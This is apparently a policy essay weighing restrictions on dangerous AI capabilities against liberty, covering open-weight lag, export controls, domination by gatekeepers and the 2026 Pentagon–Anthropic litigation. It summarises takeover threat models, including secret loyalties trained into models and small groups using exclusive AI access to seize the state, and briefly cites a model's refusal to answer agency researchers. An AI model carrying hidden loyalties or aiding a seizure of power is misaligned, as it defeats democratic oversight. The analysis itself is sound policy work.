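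Suppose misuse of a flaw-finding model does a tenth as much harm as legitimate use does good. A ban that stops 90 percent of both has a Targetedness Ratio of 1 and a product of 0.1, so it destroys ten times as much benefit as the harm it prevents. Vetting that stops 60 percent of misuse and 3 percent of legitimate use has a ratio of 20 and a product of 2, so the harm it prevents is twice the benefit it destroys. But if the vetting stops 12 percent of legitimate use, because it excludes places like the technician's hospital, the product falls to 0.5 and the vetting destroys twice as much benefit as the harm it prevents. If misuse of a pathogen-design model would do five times as much harm as legitimate use did good, even the ban would pass easily, with a product of 5.

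The product doesn't measure how much a restriction achieves. A rule that stopped 1 percent of misuse and 0.01 percent of legitimate use would score 10 in the first example but leave nearly all the danger in place.

Anderljung and Hazell think that limits on capabilities are more likely to be warranted under three conditions: later measures, such as defence and punishment, don't work well enough; the harm is large, either compared with the benefits or in absolute terms; and it is possible to design a limit that mostly leaves honest users alone. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition because they are so hard to defend against. DeepNude, a program that altered photographs of clothed people to make them look naked, met the second because it had little legitimate use. Models that find software flaws meet the first condition only in part, because people can fix the flaws.

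### Targeted and blanket restrictions

A drug-discovery model produced a list of 40,000 possible toxins. Anderljung and Hazell suggest hosting such models on the developer's servers, with a filter that blocks very toxic compounds, an approval process for researchers who work on countermeasures, and a log of who received what. They acknowledge that a determined person could train their own model. The researchers who made the list used public data and software and an old laptop. Anderljung and Hazell therefore expect controls on the physical steps to matter more, such as requiring firms that synthesise chemicals to screen their orders.

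Screening DNA orders follows the same logic. Before shipping an order, a firm that screens compares the DNA sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks the customer. Screening can catch a dangerous order whether the customer got the idea from a language model or a journal, and it burdens most biologists very little. It is weak if customers can turn to a supplier that doesn't screen, but a new model doesn't make it useless.

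Trusted access to a model is less precise, because the provider has to judge people instead of a short list of sequences. It can still help defenders a great deal. According to a paper summarised in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, disclosures of flaws by the 13 large firms that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing rose by about 120 percent, or roughly 36 more per firm each month on a base of 29. That estimate uses Chinese technology firms, which can't get the model, as the comparison group. With 26 large firms outside China as the comparison group, the gain was only about 40 percent. Even that may overstate the programme's effect, because Anthropic chose the 13 firms.

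Making a restriction more precise can also make it less liberal in other ways. A provider misjudges fewer customers if it looks for patterns across many requests, but then it has to keep a long record of use, which Mill's shopkeeper never had. Anderljung and Hazell add that such measures often work best when few people know the details, just as hidden speed cameras catch more drivers. But the technician can't appeal against criteria she has never seen, and secret criteria are hard to reconcile with the clear published standards that American courts expect of a licensing scheme.

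### Why nonproliferation may be brittle

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares nonproliferation with resilience. Nonproliferation tries to prevent harm by keeping most people from obtaining a capability. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whoever holds the capability. They favour resilience and begin their argument with nuclear weapons. Preventing the spread of these weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was feasible partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to get.

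They see no such bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are public, and rivals match the best models within months. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would therefore have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and then perhaps the publication of research. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, these restrictions would fail, and a society that had relied on them alone would have no other defense ready.

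Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence for resilience comes from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping and search sites. Companies responded by paying people who reported flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, testing their code automatically and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening synthesis orders, tracking dangerous materials, using AI to assess the risk of new compounds, and having trusted experts try to misuse AI to find gaps.

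The two strategies overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan count screening orders as resilience, while Anderljung and Hazell count it as a restriction on capabilities, since it limits what a customer can buy. Screening affects few innocent people because it applies near the end of the path to a weapon. Compulsory security standards for hospitals would also build resilience while taking away some freedom.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. They conclude that the American government should get better at ordinary policymaking. A defender of restriction can instead conclude that an official who has to decide this year should compare a restriction with the defences the government will actually build, which by Kapoor and Narayanan's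 own account may be poor.

### Where resilience may be too slow

Software fixes can help attackers. When a developer publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Every computer without the fix is then exposed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model took 31 minutes to produce its first demonstration of an attack on a flaw in the core of Windows.

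Restricting Mythos Preview no longer keeps this ability from criminals. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each when given fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that developers should deliver fixes faster, which is also a form of resilience. That is right for browsers, which largely update themselves, but much less so for hospital software.

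Axios explains that most attacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't repaired. Staff have to test a fix in case it crashes something, and installing it often means switching a system off. A critic of open release cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* observes that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, but a hospital can't. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this and accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

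An early test came in October 2026, with a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). The specialists who respond to such emergencies were under strain, which Lambert takes as a sign that the system was working. The evidence fits his view but doesn't establish it, because a disclosure shows that somebody found a flaw but gives little indication of how many people it hurt.

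Some harms also cannot be undone. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptation into three kinds: avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence stops the attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. A hospital hit by ransomware can restore its records from backups and send ambulances elsewhere. After the release of an engineered pathogen, a vaccine may save people who are not yet infected, but it cannot help those who have already died. The less reversible a harm is, the more a government needs avoidance and defence in place beforehand, and the stronger its case for restricting access if they are not.

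### How quickly open weights catch up

Researchers estimate the lead of closed models by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used an index that combines many tests and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives a lag of about three months for a study from October 2025.

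The lag on cyber tasks is more relevant to the technician. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated company network, it matched a model almost seven months older. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) reported a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They used a different measure, so the two results don't show that the lag has grown.

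The most recent figures vary by model. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. In a November test reported by Mediafax, the evaluation firm Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. An OpenAI model available only through trusted access met about 81 percent of the objectives, and a downloadable model from DeepSeek met 73 percent. Each attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

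Other evidence suggests a longer lag. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI itself warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview's large jump. A government planning a restriction should probably allow for a lag of anywhere from three months to a year.

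Withholding a model can delay attackers who can run a downloaded one by at most this much time. The delay may be shorter if somebody steals the weights. Withholding may also lengthen the lag, because developers can't easily train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers without access to the stronger model.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe, but rejects the conclusion that governments must keep terrorists from ever getting it. She distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to track who has the most powerful model can watch a few enormous computing clusters, because the frontier keeps getting more expensive. But helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching a fixed level falls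 quickly.

Bernardi and colleagues note that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, by one estimate, and that two years later another firm claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a model that needs 10,000 chips to train today would need about 120 in four years. Toner imagines a world in which bombs needed less uranium each year. Because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. Similarly, a restriction on a fixed capability has to become more intrusive over time while it achieves less.

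Toner instead proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments can make the buffer end later by modestly delaying wide release, and can make it start earlier by improving forecasts, for instance with uplift trials that give early warning. Toner supports both, so she doesn't oppose all restrictions. Bernardi and colleagues also want adaptation to complement limits on models, much as flood defences complement cuts in emissions.

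This middle position is more convincing than either indefinite nonproliferation or immediate open release, but it may still fail. Toner admits that the buffer could be too short, several threats could arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

### Months gained and months needed

Suppose open-weight models match a new flaw-finding model after six months. Finding a serious flaw in the technician's software takes one month. The software's maker takes three months to fix it, close to the 90 days that researchers usually allow, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. The hospital needs four more months to test and install the fix. Apart from the 90 days, these numbers are illustrative.

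| Policy | Attackers have the capability from month | Hospital is repaired by month | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sells the model to everyone at once | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The developer withholds it for 6 months, and a vetted partner tests the hospital's software from the start | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| The same, but the hospital installs the fix in 1 month | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| The developer withholds it for 6 months, and nobody tests the hospital's software until then | 6 | 14 | 8 |
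| The state withholds it for 12 months and bans open weights, which criminals download anyway | 6 | 20 | 14 |

The restriction helps the hospital only if somebody uses the time to repair its software. In the fourth case the danger comes later but lasts just as long. The fifth case is the worst because the technician obeys the ban and starts only in month 12, while criminals have had an equally good model since month 6. Without the ban she could have started with the open model.

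The second case is too optimistic if attackers can use a weaker model they already have to work backwards from the maker's fix to the flaw. The maker publishes the fix in month 4, so the hospital would be exposed for four months instead of two. A longer restriction wouldn't help, since attackers would no longer need the restricted model. Installing the fix in one month would cut the exposure from four months to one, so money for hospital staff may do more good here than a stricter rule.

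A restriction of this kind should therefore end when defenders have had a reasonable time to make their repairs or when an equally capable model is freely available, whichever comes first. After the repairs it has no purpose, and once the capability is freely available it has almost no effect on criminals. It should end after six months in the second case and after five months in the third. Programmers keep writing new flaws, so a rule that lasts "until software is secure" would never end. The government or company should set the end date at the start, and anyone who wants to extend it should have to show which urgent repairs remain and that attackers still lack the capability. While the restriction lasts, the government or company should also give more defenders access, starting with those whose software no partner is testing.

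The comparison is much less favourable in biology. Toner suggests broader antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring of outbreaks, which would take years to put in place. Under the rule above, a restriction on a pathogen-design model could last for as long as it kept working. But it might stop working before these defences were ready, and AISI's cyber results don't show how quickly open models catch up in biology. The decision before release matters more here, since no later rule can make up for it. Controls on DNA and other materials also matter more, because they still work when a new model matches the abilities of an old one.

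### Export controls and published weights

Governments often use export controls because they already have the legal power to impose them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the order of 12 June, which required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could receive Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A measure aimed at foreigners therefore stopped all legitimate use of the models, including by Americans.

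A developer can switch off a hosted model, but Khawam points out that it loses control once it publishes the weights, so an export rule has to apply before publication. An American rule of January 2025 controlled certain closed weights but excluded published ones, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Extending such a rule to open models would do little about foreign developers, because an American licence requirement can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek's models all come from China.

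An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to identify their users, and would do little about domestic misuse. A second Just Security article predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would push users around the world towards Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aim and keeping a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely. For example, The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in.

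These are good objections to controlling a model after its release, but they don't show that a developer should be free to release anything. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but would require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. A duty to test before publication applies at the last point where it can make a difference, though it would bind only developers within the government's reach.

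Export controls work better on chips because chips are physical objects. Toner says the controls are useless for stopping somebody who has eight chips in a basement, but can realistically limit how many groups can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. They can delay the next frontier model in a rival country, but older capabilities still spread to people with modest computers.

### Acting before the means of restraint disappear

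Toner's argument concerns misuse of a fixed capability. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more worried about systems that could cause a catastrophe themselves or build successors that could. He argues that governments may one day want to stop the training of such systems and no longer be able to. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find, but a handful of chips can run the finished model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted.

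In Barnett's account, governments could lose control if smugglers and lawful sellers scatter chips too widely to track, developers learn to train one model across many small clusters, or somebody releases a dangerous model. Some of these changes are almost impossible to reverse, and nobody knows where the point of no return lies. He therefore recommends acting early with measures he considers fairly cheap. Governments would track large stocks of chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, require developers to report what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a similar case for "building the brakes", so that people can use them if stronger evidence of danger appears.

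The argument has the same weakness as a prediction of disaster within ten years. If nobody can see the point of no return, the argument is always a reason to act now, and no evidence could show that a government acted too soon. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction where the restrictions would stop, and that question applies here too. Barnett's full regime would eventually restrict research that makes AI more capable, which is far more illiberal than keeping a list of chips and would be hard to defend in an American court.

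His early measures differ considerably in the burdens they impose. Reporting rules and inspections of the largest data centres burden a small number of rich companies, and the information would be useful even if no government ever slowed or stopped AI development. But Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers and steering them to cloud services. A university or hospital that wanted to run a model on its own machines would then depend on a few large providers, any of which could refuse to serve it.

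## The costs of concentrated control, and what can limit them

A hospital that can get a capable model only from a few large providers depends on their goodwill, even while they serve it well. Besides this dependence, concentrated control has at least three drawbacks. Whoever controls the capability may use it to abuse or seize state power. Protected sellers can overcharge customers and shut out rivals. Poorer users and other countries may get no access. These problems arise in different ways, so a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

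### Power that nobody uses

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit therefore thinks liberty requires more than the absence of interference. He calls the slave's condition domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will, without having to answer to her interests or objections.

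An access restriction creates this power by adding a gatekeeper. Suppose a provider admits the hospital technician to its trusted access programme. Nobody is now interfering with her use of the model, but the provider can close her account without giving a reason. If no rival sells anything as good, she may hesitate to complain publicly about a mistake the model made. An official who can tell the provider to drop a customer has power over both the provider and the customer.

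Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older idea of liberty, reply that it already explains what is wrong with the slave's position, since he can insult his master or be left in peace but probably can't do both. If the master would not interfere whatever the slave did, they see no loss of freedom. The two theories lead to nearly the same diagnosis of the technician's position, because nobody can be sure how a company or a government will behave after its leaders change. They differ more over the remedy. If only the probability of interference matters, a provider with a good record needs no further check. Pettit wants people to control any power they are subject to, through rules they can contest.

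On Pettit's view, a law can restrict people without dominating them. If a statute barred convicted extortionists, published its criteria and let a court correct mistakes, the technician might be less dominated than she would be under a provider's private discretion. Open weights would protect her further, because nobody can take back a copy on her own machine.

### Abuse and seizure of the state

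Judith Shklar's essay "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989) starts from cruelty, which she considered the worst thing people do to one another. She accepted that oppression has many sources but thought the agents of a modern state were the deadliest, because they have unique means of force and persuasion. She therefore wanted to spread power among many institutions and associations, so that officials who abused it would meet resistance.

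Restricting an AI model that finds software flaws can concentrate power in the officials who decide who may use it. They will usually have access themselves, and a model that finds flaws in hospital software can also find them in the phones of journalists and opposition politicians. Meanwhile, the restriction keeps the model from some of the people who would fix those flaws. Vetting also produces a list of who studies which systems, which a government could use to silence security researchers.

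*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a more extreme danger, that a few people could use AI to take over the state. Those who seize power have always needed many helpers, and helpers can refuse. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because a KGB special unit would not storm the Russian parliament. Such refusals would matter less if AI systems could do the work of soldiers, analysts and administrators. The paper describes three ways a takeover could happen. A head of state might openly replace officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI developer might train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI capabilities such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

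An access restriction can directly create exclusive use, and it makes a secret loyalty harder to discover because fewer outsiders examine the model. But nobody has carried out a coup with AI, and today's models can't replace an army. Anyone who rejects restrictions because AI-enabled epidemics are speculative should treat AI-enabled coups as speculative too. Tyranny has a long record, which is why it belonged in the comparison of expected losses, but there is no such record for the part AI might play in it.

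Preventing exclusive use does not require selling the model to everyone. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several parties who can check one another. If twenty institutions, including courts, legislative staff, rival developers and outside auditors, had fifty users each, a thousand people would have access. In the earlier example, a group of that size was very unlikely to include anyone who would cause a catastrophe. Limited sharing could therefore do much to prevent a coup while adding little danger of misuse. It would fail if one president could pressure all twenty institutions, and the technician would still have no model.

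### Market power

A restriction protects established sellers by making it harder to compete with them. Suppose identity checks, secure buildings and audits cost any developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $40 million would spend 50%. A ban on open weights removes competitors more directly, since a downloaded model is often the cheapest alternative to a hosted one.

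*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that a developer can win contracts and protection from rivals by giving the American government early access to its models. For the developer, the benefits of being named a trusted partner may outweigh the burden of complying. The developer's partners who receive a restricted model also have reason to favour the arrangement, since it puts them ahead of their competitors.

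But restrictions aren't the main reason there are so few leading developers. Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies could afford it even in an unregulated market. A company that withholds a model also loses sales, so it isn't necessarily trying to keep others out. A legislature can avoid much of the problem by exempting small firms. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would cover a system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing. If its operator offers it to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. No start-up would come near the second figure. Such thresholds don't help small customers, though, because a covered provider can still turn them away.

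### Users and countries left outside

Poorer users lose access even when nobody means to exclude them. A provider can vet a bank quickly because the bank has lawyers, a security department and probably an existing contract. A clinic in a small town has none of these, so it costs more to vet and brings in less money. If the provider has a limited number of places, it will fill most of them with banks.

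Countries lose access when officials use the border to separate safe users from unsafe ones. RUSI notes that the June order showed allies they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. Days later, European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit and did not discuss the order. A foreign hospital has even less recourse than the technician, because it can't vote for the officials who decide, and American legislators have little reason to listen to it.

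Excluded countries look for alternatives. The European Commission has proposed measures to build Europe's own computing infrastructure, and British defence firms have announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Other governments are turning to open-weight models. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI expects tighter American control to push more of the world in this direction. If so, restrictions meant to keep a capability under supervision will give foreign users a reason to switch to unsupervised models.

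Sometimes a government has good evidence that hackers in a particular country work for a hostile state, and a provider may be unable to check documents issued there. Even then, the provider can share the benefits by making sure repairs reach hospitals abroad.

### How temporary controls last

All four costs grow if a temporary restriction becomes permanent. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht calls this process a ratchet, in which officials overreach, retreat after protests, and keep part of what they took. They then add another control with each new fear. By his account, the administration stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to hold back its 5.6 models, although no law gave it the authority to do either. The developers obeyed because they feared something worse and were increasingly worried about their own products.

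Leicht expects the executive order on pre-release reviews to have a similar effect. It puts the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of determining which models count as a security matter. Once the agency sees every such model before release, its staff will notice that they could intervene. They can delay a model without forbidding it by finding a worrying feature, taking longer over the tests, or replying on Monday instead of Friday.

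Officials have reasons to keep a control that no longer works. If they lift it and an attack follows, the public will blame them, but few people notice when keeping it leaves hospitals unprotected. Firms with access may lobby to keep their advantage. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) also warns that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place, citing a 1992 US law on home taping that personal computers made obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

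The ratchet isn't inevitable. In 2000 the government gave up most controls on publishing encryption code, and Harris and Cho record in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the government lifted the June export controls after 18 days. Leicht would answer that the review process remained. So far the evidence fits the pattern he describes, but it covers less than a year of policy under one administration.

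### The case for spreading the capability

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, made an early argument against concentrated control in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals to license the development of powerful models. He argued that a general model is a tool like a pen or a printing press, so nobody can guarantee when building it that every later use will be safe. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead of development. Licensing, he argued, would divide people into those with full access to the model and those who could use it only on someone else's terms. Howard thought this might undo gains of the Enlightenment, when power and knowledge spread beyond a small elite.

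Howard's argument is a dilemma. If AI is not very powerful, licensing it does needless damage. If it is powerful enough to threaten society, giving it only to a few companies and officials creates an imbalance of power so severe that it may itself destroy society. Howard added that AI this powerful would attract everyone who wanted to steal it or take over the licensing body.

The dilemma leaves out capabilities that are very useful for destruction but not much use for ruling. Detailed help with making a pathogen more contagious could enable one person to kill millions, but it would do little to help a president stay in office, so filtering it out of public models concentrates hardly any political power. By contrast, a government or company can use hacking, surveillance, persuasion and general office work every day to get what it wants. Howard's warning therefore applies much more strongly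 to restrictions on these abilities, and most strongly to withholding a whole general-purpose model.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts more of the danger. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and preferring those that work without a central authority. His examples include cleaner indoor air to slow epidemics, more secure software, and cryptography that lets a person prove a fact about herself without revealing anything else. Such cryptography could help with trusted access, since the technician could prove that a hospital employs her without giving the provider her name. Winter and Bullock describe d/acc as a way to avoid developing transformative AI in a closed and securitised setting.

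Flaw-finding models fit this scheme no better than they fit Bostrom's differential technological development. Buterin also doubts that building defences will always be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested making developers and users liable for harm and, if that were too weak, having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies renewed their approval every week. The bodies could approve only all the chips or none, so no country could use the switch to stop a rival's research while continuing its own. The switch would therefore give nobody the selective power over others that worries Pettit. It would still be extremely burdensome, and it would not affect small models already running on ordinary computers.

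### When wide access destroys liberty

Spreading a dangerous tool also spreads the power to dominate. A criminal who can shut down the technician's hospital whenever he likes has her at his mercy, even if he never does it. Pettit's theory covers domination by private actors as well as by the state, so it gives the state a reason to disarm him. Leicht makes a similar point about early nation states, which took the means of violence away from warlords and aristocrats. Most people probably became freer as a result, although they then had to restrain the state.

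*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, applies this reasoning to AI. They compare advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments have tried to keep out of private hands, and propose treating the most dangerous AI capabilities the same way. Governments would track the best chips roughly as they track fissile material, developers would protect their weights from theft, and hosted models would refuse requests that could help with mass-casualty attacks. They think that where attack is much easier than defence, good users could not offset bad ones even if access were widespread. For example, a pathogen released by one user spreads before any number of others can develop a vaccine.

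Amodei argues for concern about both AI misuse and concentrated power. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns that AI could give a disturbed individual the skills of a trained virologist, so he supports safeguards that deny such help. It also warns that governments and AI companies could use AI to seize or entrench power. A federal court later quoted passages calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development within the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Because he runs a company that stands to gain from some restrictions on its competitors, his support for them is weaker evidence than his admission that companies like his need watching.

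The case for restriction is still stronger for pathogen design than for tools that defenders need. But neither side's argument shows who should hold a capability that must stay restricted, or how outsiders can stop the holder from misusing it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 shows the leverage a government can have over a developer. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under contracts that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree on 24 February 2026, and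 threatened otherwise to either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the service.

The two threats contradict each other. Designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk would treat it as a possible danger to national security, while invoking the Defense Production Act would treat it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

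On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it the hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires, and violated the statute Hegseth had used. The department's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three challenged actions. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could secretly alter its models after delivery, but the government later conceded that the company had no such access. The remaining justification was that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin also noted that the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and was discussing work with its Mythos model. The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

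The government had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority held that this law does not require a hostile motive and that the secretary's judgment only has to be reasonable. The majority accepted his concern that lives might be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had described what appears to be the same incident, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought that the second law also requires malicious intent.

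Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives the best argument for the department. He accepts that judges may review national security claims and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thinks a supplier of something critical to a military mission should not reserve control over its lawful uses. This is a serious concern about domination, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. The argument supports ending the contract, and perhaps keeping the model out of military systems, but not telling contractors to avoid the company in their unrelated work.

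The government's treatment of other suppliers also weakens its case. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts with the department also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The wording or enforcement may differ, but if the limits are nearly the same, it is hard to see why the government treats one company as a security risk and the other as a partner.

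The California ruling blocks one designation, but the other still allows the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) says the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, but bases this on limited evidence, three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

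Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts at once. A smaller developer might have given in before the deadline, and outsiders might never have learned of the dispute. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief to the appeals court in which seventeen former officials warn that other developers may now avoid adopting safeguards that the department dislikes. So the government's leverage may reduce the limits on how officials use AI, even while they tighten limits on everyone else.

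### Rules for the gatekeeper

Whoever restricts access can publish the criteria. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. The European Union's AI Act lets its AI Office demand information and evaluate models under public articles, while the American executive order sets its threshold in secret. With published criteria, the technician could find out whether to apply and what proof to bring. Rivals could also see whether a provider exempted its friends from its own rules.

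The gatekeeper should also record its reasons and evidence before it acts. The former officials note that in the Anthropic case, Hegseth announced his decision four days before he issued the formal determination. They call reaching a conclusion before justifying it a hallmark of pretext. An advance record can't guarantee honesty, but it prevents officials from searching for a better reason after somebody sues. It also gives researchers a prediction to test later.

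An appeal is useful only if someone other than the person who refused access reviews it. A provider could have a second team review refusals within, say, ten working days and send the remaining disputes to an outside arbitrator. The technician would submit a letter from her hospital and a description of the software she wants to test. Appeals can also help the provider find errors in its vetting criteria, which are probably wrong if the arbitrator reverses most refusals of small hospitals.

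Expiry dates help keep emergency restrictions from becoming permanent, but less well than their supporters hope. Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the PATRIOT Act of 2001 to expire in 2005. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring a larger majority for each extension. An emergency power would need a simple majority of the legislature at first, 60 percent after two months, then 70 and finally 80 percent. A minority could then block the renewal of a control that had become merely convenient, but also of one that was still necessary. For AI, the rising threshold might apply only when officials had not shown that the restriction still served its purpose.

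Equal treatment means that two applicants who pose the same risk get the same answer, as do two developers with the same contract terms. This reduces domination because a gatekeeper can no longer reward loyalty or punish criticism. But it doesn't help anyone the rule itself excludes, such as a small hospital that can't pay a $50,000 fee charged to every applicant.

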